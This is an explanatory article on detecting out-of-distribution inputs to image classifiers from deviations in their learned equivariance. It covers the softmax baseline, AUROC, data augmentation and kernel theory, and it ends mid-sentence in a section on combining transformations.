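# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from deviations in a neural network's learned equivariance

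## What are equivariance and out-of-distribution inputs?

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognizing when a trained neural network receives an input unlike its training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list, with the probabilities adding up to one. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", a classifier given a chest X-ray must still divide its probability between them, and it may well assign 95% to "cat".

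*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Training teaches a cat-dog classifier the features that separate cats from dogs, but gives it no reason to learn what separates either animal from everything else. It can therefore confidently classify an airplane as a cat if the airplane shares some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes a medical example, in which CheXnet, a classifier trained on chest X-rays, labels an X-ray of a knee as showing lung disease.

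One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to rotate or flip them and check how the network's output changes. To understand why this could work, it helps to know which inputs count as out-of-distribution and how rotating or flipping an input should affect the output.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution describes how likely each possible input is to come from the source of the training data. Inputs drawn from this distribution are called in-distribution, and inputs drawn from a different one are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, found that earlier work had not formally defined the term, and proposed a definition. A distribution is OOD if some region of possible inputs and labels holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. For a dataset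 of animals, pictures of cars are OOD. The definition applies to whole distributions, but a detector in use has to work from one picture at a time.

Distributions can differ by a semantic shift, in which new classes appear, or by a covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but look different because of lighting, style or image quality. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, used this distinction to sort its test sets into near-OOD data, which show only a semantic shift from the training data, and far-OOD data, which also show an obvious covariate shift. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox photographed in a garden is near-OOD and the X-ray is far-OOD.

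The standard test sets follow the same pattern. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues take the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, but of other kinds. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many kinds of things that they could not separate near from far by content. They instead grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, and the near-OOD sets are the ones on which detectors did worse.

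Blurry photographs of dogs have a different distribution from sharp ones, so they are OOD in the literal sense. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count them as in-distribution, because "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should give it. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same convention, under which flagging a blurry photograph of a dog as OOD is a false alarm.

An OOD input also differs from an ordinary input that the classifier mislabels. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, the correct class was one of its options, but none of the options is correct for the X-ray. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats detecting these two kinds of input as related problems and proposes the same simple score for both.

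### The softmax baseline and AUROC

Their score is the classifier's own highest class probability. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The softmax baseline flags an input when the largest p_k is low.

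The formula also shows where the method is weak. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give 95% cat, and so do logits of 1 and −2. An X-ray that looks slightly like a cat and not at all like a dog can therefore get the same 95% as a clear photograph of a cat. Because the exponential grows fast, a small gap between logits also becomes a large gap between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

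The baseline still worked on that noise, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. A detector needs OOD inputs to score differently from in-distribution ones, whatever the absolute scores. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

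Suppose the highest class probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 for four photographs of cats and dogs, and 0.97, 0.70 and 0.55 for three X-rays. Let the OOD score be one minus the probability. The X-ray at 0.55 scores higher than all four photographs, the X-ray at 0.70 scores higher than three, and the X-ray at 0.97 scores higher than only the photograph at 0.99. The X-ray therefore scores higher in eight of the twelve possible pairs of an X-ray and a photograph, which gives an AUROC of about 67%.

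A user still has to choose a threshold to act on the scores. Flagging everything below a probability of 0.75 would catch two of the three X-rays but also wrongly flag one of the four photographs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can perform poorly at the threshold the user needs.

On real data the baseline does fairly well. Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC as follows:

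| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.02% | 85.23% |

It remains a standard point of comparison. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that it averages 81.55% over five OOD test sets for ImageNet, compared with 87.15% for ReAct, a later method.

The results are worse at a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues tested the baseline and three similar scores on 14 ImageNet classifiers, with the threshold set so that 95% of in-distribution images passed. On average, more than 60% of the OOD images also passed. They attribute this to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A low top probability means that the classifier is unsure *which* class applies, which is different from being unsure whether any class applies. An ordinary ImageNet photograph containing several objects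 gets a low top probability even though nothing about it is unfamiliar. Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got probabilities so similar to those of ordinary photographs that the scores separated the two about as well as chance.

### Transformations, orbits and equivariance

Another signal comes from comparing the network's outputs on several versions of the same input. A transformation g is a rule that turns one input into another of the same kind, such as rotating a picture by 90 degrees or flipping it left to right. The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed versions. If the transformations are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the orbit of a cat photograph contains four photographs of the same cat, one of them upright.

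Mathematicians usually require the transformations to form a group, which means that applying one after another gives a transformation that is also in the set, and that each can be undone. Rotations and flips meet these conditions, but masking out part of a sound recording doesn't, because the masked part can't be recovered. The property defined next still makes sense for masks.

A function f, here the network, is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a known, corresponding way:

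f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)).

On the left, the input x is transformed by g and then passed through the network. On the right, x goes through the network first, and a second transformation g' acts on the output. Equivariance means that both give the same result for every x and every g in the set. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) points out that g and g' need not be the same operation. For example, g may move pixels while g' moves coordinates or does nothing.

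The transformation g' is easy to see in an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses this example: when the image rotates, the predicted box should rotate with it. Suppose the image is 100 pixels on each side, with positions counted from the top left corner, and the detector draws a box around a cat from (10, 20) to (40, 30). A quarter-turn clockwise moves the point (a, b) to (100 − b, a), so the wide, flat box should become a tall, narrow one from (70, 10) to (80, 40). Here g rotates the image and g' applies the coordinate rule to the box.

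A classifier's output should usually stay the same when its input is transformed. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a quarter-turn, so a classifier that gave 90% cat and 10% dog before the turn should give the same percentages afterwards. In the equation, g' is then the identity, the operation that changes nothing, so f(g(x)) = f(x). This special case is called invariance.

Whether a transformation should preserve the label depends on the data. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, require that transformed examples, together with their labels, follow roughly the same distribution as the originals.

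### Built-in and learned equivariance

A network can get this property from its architecture or from its training.

Built-in equivariance comes from the architecture. An ordinary convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image and records how strongly each spot matches. If the image shifts by ten pixels, the map of matches also shifts by ten pixels, apart from effects at the edges. The layer doesn't handle rotation this way, because a filter that responds to vertical stripes does not respond to the same stripes lying flat. Cohen and Welling solved this for quarter-turns by applying every filter in all four orientations and keeping a separate map for each. When the image makes a quarter-turn, each map makes a quarter-turn and moves into the next orientation's place, so the change is exactly predictable and no information is lost.

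A simpler way to get invariance is to run the network on every member of the orbit and average the outputs. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) used this method in a small synthetic experiment. Rotating the input only changes the order of the copies, so the average stays the same. This is true whatever the network's weights or the picture's content, so it holds for an untrained network as well as a trained one, and for the X-ray as well as the cat.

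Learned equivariance comes from training, most often through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the training examples. Chen and colleagues set out the procedure. At each step the training program draws a small batch of examples, applies a randomly chosen transformation to each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the results. Over many steps this amounts to minimizing

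(1/n) Σ_i average over g of L(θ, g(x_i)),

where x_1 to x_n are the training examples with their labels, θ stands for the weights and L is the error, or loss. In words, it is the error averaged over the orbits of the training examples. The sum contains cats and dogs at every angle. It has no term for an X-ray at any angle, so the training objective does not directly require consistent answers about one.

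Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, therefore expect a network trained this way to be only approximately equivariant, and only on data like its training data. But they proved that if one trains many very wide networks from different random starting points, with full augmentation, and averages their outputs, the average is equivariant for all inputs, including OOD ones, even though the individual networks are not. The proof assumes infinite width and an average over all possible starting points, so real ensembles are only approximately equivariant.

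In Adly's experiment, networks classified points in a ring by their angle, a task with a known rotational symmetry. A network trained with augmentation but run on a single input at a time did not reach the target accuracy, while the orbit-averaging network did. When Adly also averaged the augmented network's outputs over the orbit at test time, the two networks matched exactly. Augmentation had supplied the same training signal, but only the averaging enforced the symmetry on new inputs.

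### The detection idea

Learned equivariance isn't guaranteed to hold on OOD inputs, and *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) uses this to detect them: "we propose using deviations from equivariance to test OOD-ness". The network f is run on both an input x and g(x), where g is a transformation of a kind used in training. If the network is equivariant, f(g(x)) should equal g'(f(x)). This should roughly hold on a familiar input, because training enforced it on many similar inputs. It is more likely to fail on an unfamiliar input, so a large deviation counts as evidence that the input is OOD. For example, the cat-dog classifier might give the upright X-ray 95% cat and the same X-ray on its side 30% cat. The softmax baseline would accept the upright X-ray, but the drop of 65 percentage points would be evidence that it is OOD. The method needs no examples of OOD inputs in advance, and Kaur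 and colleagues tried it on both images and sounds. It only works when equivariance is learned, because a network with exact built-in equivariance has zero deviation on every input.

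## Why does learned equivariance weaken on unfamiliar inputs?

With data augmentation, the training loss is computed only on transformed copies of the training images. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out that a network can therefore reach zero training error while being invariant only on the training images. Whether it is also invariant on other images depends on the kind of model and how it generalizes.

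### Why linear models are different

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) proves that augmentation makes a linear model, the simplest kind, invariant on every input if the loss is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For example, a model might take a picture with two pixels, x_1 and x_2, and output w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2. If the transformation swaps the pixels, the model is invariant exactly when w_1 = w_2. Augmented training presents each picture both ways round, so the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same training loss. Because the loss is strictly convex, the halfway weights (2, 2) give a lower loss than either. The best weights must therefore be equal, which makes the model invariant even on pictures unlike its training data.

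The proof doesn't carry over to neural networks. Their loss is not convex in the weights, and averaging the weights of two equally good networks usually gives a worse one. A nonlinear network can also behave one way near the training data and another way elsewhere, so a network that gives the same output for a cat at every angle won't necessarily do so for an X-ray.

Azulay and Weiss call a system fully invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, and partially invariant if it does so only for patterns that resemble the training set. Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine, a classifier that compares new inputs with stored training examples. If the stored examples include shifted copies, the classifier handles shifts of those patterns correctly, but it may not handle shifts of other patterns correctly.

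### Separate features for each orientation

A network can be partially invariant by learning different features for different angles. Suppose the cat-dog classifier recognizes upright cats by their pointed ears and sideways cats by their whiskers. Real cats have both, so it gives "cat" a probability of 95% at either angle. An X-ray might contain a shape like a pointed ear but nothing like whiskers. The probability of "cat" would then drop when the upright X-ray is turned on its side.

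Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, found this kind of solution in small networks. They trained five-layer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset in four orientations, leaving out the 9s because they look like upside-down 6s. One version relied on augmentation alone, while the other also had weight tying, which builds in the invariance by sharing weights across the rotations.

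| | Augmentation only | Weight tying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Logit invariance error | 98.6 | 0 |
| Saliency similarity | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The logit invariance error is half the squared distance between the logits before and after a rotation, averaged over images and rotations. To compute saliency similarity, Moskalev and colleagues mapped the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction at each orientation, turned the maps back to a common angle and measured their overlap, with 1 meaning identical maps. A score of 0.17 means the network relied on largely different parts of a digit at different angles. For sideways shifts, the similarity was higher, at 0.57.

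The two networks were almost equally accurate because the softmax function can turn very different logits into nearly the same probabilities. With two classes, logits of 12 and 0 and logits of 20 and 0 both give the first class a probability above 99.99%, even though the logit invariance error between them is 32. Inside the network, too, different orientations of one digit could land far apart while staying within the region for the correct class, and nothing in training pushed them closer together.

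Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, also looked for shared features by comparing gradients, the changes to the weights that would reduce the error on a given example. If a network uses the same features for all four orientations of a picture, the gradients for the four copies should point in the same direction. Lyle compared batches of 32 unrelated CIFAR-10 images with batches of eight images in four orientations each. The gradients of rotated copies aligned in networks that average over all four orientations. In the network trained with augmentation, they were no more aligned than those of unrelated pictures, so an update based on the upright copy was no more likely to help with the sideways copy than with an unrelated picture.

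Features for different orientations can still have a regular relationship. *SEIS* (2026) measured how predictably a network's inner layers respond to affine transformations, which include rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Augmenting the training data with these transformations increased equivariance in the deeper layers of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. In another network, which compresses an image then rebuilds its spatial detail, augmentation raised the equivariance score of an early rebuilding layer from about 0.44 to 0.63. Moskalev and colleagues' perceptrons may therefore be an extreme case, since they have to learn all their spatial structure from the data.

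### Invariance on typical and atypical images

Azulay and Weiss studied shifts in convolutional networks. A convolutional layer's output shifts along with the image, but most of these networks also skip positions between layers to save computation. In InceptionResNetV2 the skipping amounts to a factor of 60, so the architecture guarantees exact invariance only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one in 3,600 of the possible shifts. The network has to learn invariance to the other shifts.

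Researchers trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with images shrunk and moved around on a black background, or with images enlarged and cropped. They then shifted test images by one pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. Each kind of augmentation helped mainly on images prepared in the same way, and they saw no evidence that the networks had learned translation invariance in general. By contrast, a network without subsampling was exactly invariant, even on image sizes absent from its training. A detector's test transformation should therefore match one used in training, because familiar inputs may also show large deviations if it doesn't.

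Azulay and Weiss's ImageNet experiment is more direct evidence that deviations in equivariance can help detect unfamiliar inputs. They used a trained network's features to measure how closely each of 1,000 validation images resembled its ten nearest training images. For example, most ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the face in the center, so a terrier seen from a distance among other objects is atypical. They cropped all the images as in training and shifted them by one pixel. The predicted class almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. The pattern was similar in all three networks they tested.

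The skipped positions only partly explain this. Azulay and Weiss repeated the test on networks that blur their internal maps before skipping positions, a standard remedy. A one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class for up to 20% of atypical images.

Azulay and Weiss used an image's resemblance to the training data to predict the deviation. A detector has to work backwards, inferring from a large deviation that an image is unlike the training data. This inference is less reliable because a large deviation can also come from an unusual photograph of a familiar class, as all 1,000 images in the experiment were in-distribution.

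### From digits to clothing and back

Lyle and colleagues tested inputs much further from the training data. They trained one fully connected network on MNIST and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. Both training sets included every picture in four orientations. During training, they measured how much each network's outputs varied over the orbits of test images from its own dataset and from the other one.

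Each network reached a low variance on its own dataset. But the digit network's variance on clothing rose during training, even as its variance on digits fell. One likely reason is that an untrained network makes low-confidence predictions for every input, so its predictions can't differ much between rotations. As the network becomes more confident, its predictions for different rotations of a shoe can differ more. A network's variance on the dataset it wasn't trained on also differed more between training runs with different random starting points. This would be expected if the training data don't determine the network's function on those inputs, so each run learns a different one.

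Invariance learned from clothing also transferred better to digits than invariance learned from digits did to clothing. Lyle suggests that this is because clothing is more visually diverse. Clothing images contain many shapes, including some close to simple strokes, while digit images contain nothing like a textured coat. A network may be able to extend its invariance to inputs that lie roughly between its training examples, but not to inputs outside their range.

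A detector built on the clothing network would therefore have a weaker signal on digits than a digit detector would have on clothing, even though both cases involve the same two datasets. To predict the signal, we need to know whether the training data are varied enough to cover the new inputs, as well as how different the datasets look to a person.

Moskalev and colleagues interpolated linearly between their rotated digits and rotated clothing, with a drift of 0 meaning only digits and 1 meaning only clothing. At each step they measured how much the predicted probabilities changed under rotation. For the network trained with augmentation alone, invariance deteriorated quickly even at a slight drift. The weight-tied network's invariance error stayed low throughout, as did that of a network trained with an additional penalty for changing its output under rotation.

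This suggests that an input doesn't have to be completely unlike the training data to produce a signal, which is encouraging for detection. However, a harmless change in image quality might also produce one. Both sets of experiments used small grayscale images and networks without convolutions, and Moskalev and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for other architectures and training methods.

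### A theory of partly seen classes

In the experiments above, the training data contained every class at every angle. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied training sets in which some classes appear at every angle but another does not. For example, they trained networks on digits in eight orientations but left out the upright 5s. A network that had learned from the other digits that rotation doesn't matter should still recognize an upright 5.

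A perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a set of patches) all did well on new digits in the orientations they had seen, but considerably worse on the missing ones. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did, because the missing orientation then had closer neighbors in the training set.

Their theory explains this using a known simplification. As networks become infinitely wide, training them becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of an input x as

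f(x) = a_1·k(x, x_1) + … + a_n·k(x, x_n).

Here x_1 to x_n are the training examples, the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, and the weights a_1 to a_n make the predictions match the training labels. The architecture fixes the kernel in advance, so training cannot change which inputs count as similar.

In the simplest case there are two classes, labeled +1 and −1, each consisting of one picture in N orientations. Perin and Deny arrange the pictures in a circle so that the classes alternate, and assume that the similarity of two pictures depends only on how many steps apart they are. If one picture is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

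error = (1/λ_N) / average of (1/λ).

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. Each one measures how strongly the kernel supports labels that vary around the circle at a particular frequency. The correct labels alternate between +1 and −1, the highest possible frequency, and λ_N is the eigenvalue for that pattern.

Consider one cat and one dog, each upright and upside down, with the upright cat missing. Let every picture have similarity 1 to itself, s to the other picture of the same animal, and d to both pictures of the other animal. The eigenvalues are then 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d, the last of which is λ_N. The correct label for the cat is +1, so the prediction is 1 minus the error:

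| Similarity to same animal (s) | Similarity to other animal (d) | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.73 | −0.73 (dog) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 (cat) |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.44 (cat) |

In the first row, the upright cat looks more like the dogs than like the upside-down cat, and the model calls it a dog. The model gets the answer right if the two animals look less alike, or if the two orientations of the cat look more alike. These are the two conditions Perin and Deny identify: classes must be far enough apart, and the pictures in each orbit must be close enough together. The model saw the dog in both orientations in every row, but that doesn't teach it that a cat is still a cat when turned upside down.

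On pairs of rotated digits, the formula closely tracked the errors of very wide perceptrons, and ordinary trained networks followed the same general pattern. One convolutional network did better than expected from the theory. It averaged its features over all positions, which guarantees invariance to shifts but not to rotations, yet its errors on rotated digits were very small. Perin and Deny speculate that rotated copies of a digit share enough local structure for such a network to match them.

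An input from a new class is a harder case than an upright 5, because the training data contain no example of its class at any angle. The formula doesn't apply directly, since an X-ray has no correct label for a cat-dog classifier. But the prediction is still a sum of similarities, so the output for each rotated copy depends on which training pictures that copy resembles, and different copies may resemble different classes. Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. If the training data are missing some orientations, the rotated copies of an X-ray can therefore produce different outputs.

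Suppose instead that every training picture appears in every orientation. For a kernel that respects rotation, the sideways X-ray is then exactly as similar to the sideways cats as the upright X-ray is to the upright cats, so the sums are equal. Gerken and Kessel prove that, in this case, the average of many very wide networks is equivariant on all inputs. An individual network can still deviate, because training cancels the effect of its random starting weights on the training examples but not necessarily on other inputs. According to kernel theory, the signal under full augmentation therefore comes from the remaining effects of the starting weights, which is consistent with the large differences between training runs that Lyle and colleagues saw on unfamiliar data.

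It isn't clear how much of this applies to practical networks. The theory assumes a fixed kernel, but real networks learn features, which changes which inputs they treat as similar. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that deeper networks, larger datasets or other ways of scaling the weights would let a network learn a symmetry and apply it to new classes. For real digits, they also had to average the table of similarities to fit the formula, a step they justify only by its results.

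### Large pretrained models

Even vision models trained on enormous image collections can be sensitive to one-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested two large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They shifted the crop of an ImageNet photograph by one pixel and checked whether the model's internal representation still matched it to the same image, out of 1,300 in the same class. For about 40% of photographs, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match.

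A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest match about 15% of the time but its predicted class only 2.4% of the time. The experiment used ordinary photographs, so it shows that deviations occur on familiar inputs, but not that they grow on unfamiliar ones. A detector therefore has to test whether a deviation is larger than usual, and the usual size depends on which output it compares.

There is also evidence that large models handle rotation well. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested four families of pretrained models, including CLIP and two versions of DINO, on problems that require matching an object with a rotated view of it. In all four families, the earlier layers contained the information needed for the text-based problems, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it through to their final layers. A model's earlier layers can therefore contain the information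 needed to match rotated views even when its final representation does not.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, compared familiar and unfamiliar images more directly. They showed pairs of images to models that accept both pictures and text, and asked whether rotating the first image could produce the second. The models recognized the following shares of the pairs that really were rotated copies:

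| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 78.6% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognizing the content and do worse when it is unfamiliar. The drop in performance from photographs to sketches fits this, although sketches also contain less detail. GPT-5.2's results fit less well, since it did worse on printed letters than on characters from many rare scripts. The tests with changes of size gave clearer support, as Gemini-2.5-Pro matched printed English letters with 99.5% accuracy and the characters from 50 scripts with 82.6%.

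Recognizing a rotation is also a different task from giving the same answer before and after one. When Qiu and colleagues asked the models to name the object in a rotated pair, every model was at least 94% accurate, even on sketches. They also compared several vision models' internal representations before and after rotation, which is closer to what a detector would do. The representations became less similar as the angle grew, but the drop was not consistently larger for unfamiliar scripts. For DINOv2, similarity fell most steeply on printed English letters.

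## How is a deviation from equivariance measured for one input?

To use equivariance for detection, we need a number for how far the network's response to a transformed input is from the expected one. Kaur and colleagues define it as

score(x; g) = L[M(g(x)), g'M(x)].

Here M is the network, g and g' are the input and output transformations from the definition of equivariance, and the loss function L measures the mismatch between the network's actual output on the transformed input and the output predicted by equivariance. In the earlier object-detector example, a quarter-turn should move the box around the cat to (70, 10)–(80, 40). If the network instead draws a box from (67, 10) to (80, 44), two coordinates are off by 3 and 4 pixels, and using squared distance as L gives a score of 3² + 4² = 25. Computing the score doesn't require the correct label of x, so an out-of-distribution detector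 can compute it for any input.

Kaur and colleagues applied this formula to sounds by comparing a classifier's outputs before and after a transformation. To apply it to images, they trained a network to predict which transformation had been applied and used its error as the score.

### Comparing outputs before and after

For a classifier, g' is the identity, so the score compares M(g(x)) with M(x). Kaur and colleagues used the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs.

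Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and horse) receives a photograph of a cat, a chest X-ray and a picture of gravel, each before and after a quarter-turn. Three possible losses give these scores:

| Image | Before | After | Squared distance | KL divergence | Squared logit distance (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) | 0.0008 | 0.0030 | 0.060 |
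| X-ray | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) | 0.455 | 0.626 | 5.48 |
| Gravel | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0018 |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(p, q) = p_1·ln(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K·ln(p_K/q_K),

where p is the output before the transformation and q is the output after it. The last column compares logits. Because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, many sets of logits fit each row. The table gives the smallest squared distance that is possible.

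All three losses clearly separate the X-ray from the cat. But the gravel scores lower than the cat on all three, because the classifier can't identify it at either angle and gives nearly identical outputs for both. Any threshold that accepts the cat therefore also accepts the gravel.

Kaur and colleagues found that KL divergence performed relatively poorly. They suggest this is because KL can be low both on familiar inputs, where the network has learned the right invariance, and on unfamiliar ones, where both outputs are close to uniform. However, the table shows that squared distance has the same weakness, so this doesn't explain why KL would do worse.

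Another possible reason is that KL depends on ratios between probabilities, so it can be large when a small probability becomes tiny. Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat before a flip and 99.99% after it. Both outputs are confident and agree on the class, but the probability of "dog" falls by a factor of 1,000. The KL divergence is 0.60, almost as high as the X-ray's, while the squared distance is only 0.02.

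KL doesn't always do worse. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) used the KL divergence between a classifier's outputs before and after a transformation to find misclassified images in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. With a left-right flip, the AUROC was 80.9%, compared with 80.7% for the softmax baseline. Squared distance and a symmetrical version of KL gave consistent results. But these misclassified images belong to known classes, so the choice of loss may matter more for OOD inputs.

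Comparing logits can reveal changes that softmax removes. If the gravel's logits fall from (5.03, 5.00, 5.00) to (2.00, 2.03, 2.00), the probabilities are those in the table, but the squared logit distance is about 27. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also trained a small network to recognize errors from the classifier's outputs, and it consistently did better with logits than with probabilities.

However, logits can also vary a lot on familiar inputs, as they did in the digit classifier that Moskalev and colleagues trained with augmentation alone. A squared logit distance of 27 would be well below average for that network. Logits therefore help only if they change more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

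A score can also include confidence directly. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) proposes effective invariance, a measure that is low if the predicted class changes or the classifier is unconfident. Flagging inputs with low values would catch the gravel as well as the X-ray. But this detector partly repeats the softmax baseline, so it would also tend to flag familiar photographs that contain several objects.

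### Predicting the transformation

Transformation prediction needs a network trained for it. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018) describes the basic procedure. The training program applies every transformation in a fixed set to every training image and labels each copy with the transformation that produced it. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the copy.

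Kaur and colleagues write the score for this form as L[M(g(x)), g], the mismatch between the predicted transformation and the real one. For a short list of transformations, L can be the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If the network gives 85% to the correct answer, "90 degrees", for a cat on its side, the score is 0.16. If it gives only 20% to the correct answer for a rotated X-ray, the score is 1.61. For transformations with continuous parameters, the network can estimate the parameters and L can be the squared error.

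The error should be larger on unfamiliar inputs if the network has to recognize an object to tell how it has been rotated. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The rotation angle is chosen at random, so it is independent of the image's class. But given the rotated image, knowing the class helps predict the angle, because it is easier to see which way up a cat is after recognizing it as a cat.

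They tested this by varying how much class information a rotation predictor could use. Also training it to classify the images improved its rotation predictions slightly, while training it to discard class information worsened them by a larger margin. Even then, the predictor did better than guessing, so other features, such as texture, must also reveal the angle.

How much the network needs to recognize depends on the transformation. If every rotated picture had its angle printed in the corner, a network could learn to read the angle and ignore the rest. Its error would then be as low for an X-ray as for a cat. Wang and colleagues found something close to this when they trained networks to detect whether an image had been converted to grayscale. The training error was nearly zero, but the learned features were hardly more useful for classification than those of an untrained network. Rotations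 and vertical flips gave much more useful features.

### Is transformation prediction really equivariance?

Kaur and colleagues derive L[M(g(x)), g] from their general formula by choosing a g' that maps every output to g. If g is a quarter-turn, g' maps every output to "90 degrees". They call this "a special type of equivariance" in which the output doesn't depend on the input.

The equation f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)) holds if the network always names the right transformation, but no network that sees only the transformed picture can do this for every input. Suppose x shows a cat lying on its side, already a quarter-turn from upright. After another quarter-turn, the correct answer is "90 degrees". But the result is identical to an upright cat after a half-turn, for which the correct answer is "180 degrees". The equation can therefore hold only if the original pictures are all in a standard position.

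This g' also lacks the properties that mathematicians require when the transformations form a group. It can't be undone, because it turns every output into "90 degrees", and applying it twice gives "90 degrees" when two quarter-turns should give "180 degrees". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that research on this kind of training uses "equivariance" loosely, to mean only that the network's features are sensitive to the transformation.

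A network that estimates an object's orientation can be strictly equivariant, meaning that its estimate should increase by 90 degrees whenever the input makes a quarter-turn, whatever the estimate was before. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) defines a canonicalization function this way. Such a function estimates how an input has been transformed so that another step can return it to a standard form. According to *CP$^2$* (2025), networks of this kind usually learn under the assumption that correct training data have not been transformed. If the estimate for every original picture is 0 degrees, strict equivariance requires an estimate of 90 degrees after a quarter-turn, which agrees with Kaur and colleagues' rule.

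The deviation from strict equivariance and the transformation prediction score can disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network estimates a rotation of 90 degrees for an upright X-ray and 180 degrees after a quarter-turn. The estimate has increased by 90 degrees, so the deviation from strict equivariance is zero. But the transformation prediction score is high, because the correct estimate after the turn was 90 degrees. A high score can therefore mean that the network has not learned a standard orientation for the input, even if its estimate changes by the same angle as the input. A photo of a familiar subject, such as a cat, would give the same result if the camera were held sideways.

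Kaur and colleagues' image detector avoids this problem by using a design from *AVT* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). One network encodes both the original and the transformed image, and a small second network, the decoder, estimates the transformation from the two encodings. If an image of a sideways cat is rotated by 90 degrees, the two images differ by 90 degrees, so the right answer doesn't depend on a standard position.

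Qi and colleagues also argue that this training makes the encodings equivariant. Ideally, the encoding of the original image and the transformation together determine the encoding of the transformed image, which implicitly defines a rule g' acting on the encodings. Calling this design equivariant is therefore better justified for its encodings than for its output. The score measures only whether the decoder can recover the transformation, so it tests the equivariance of the encodings indirectly.

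### Combining several transformations

An unfamiliar input may happen to give a small deviation under one transformation. Kaur and colleagues therefore draw n transformations independently at random and add up the scores:

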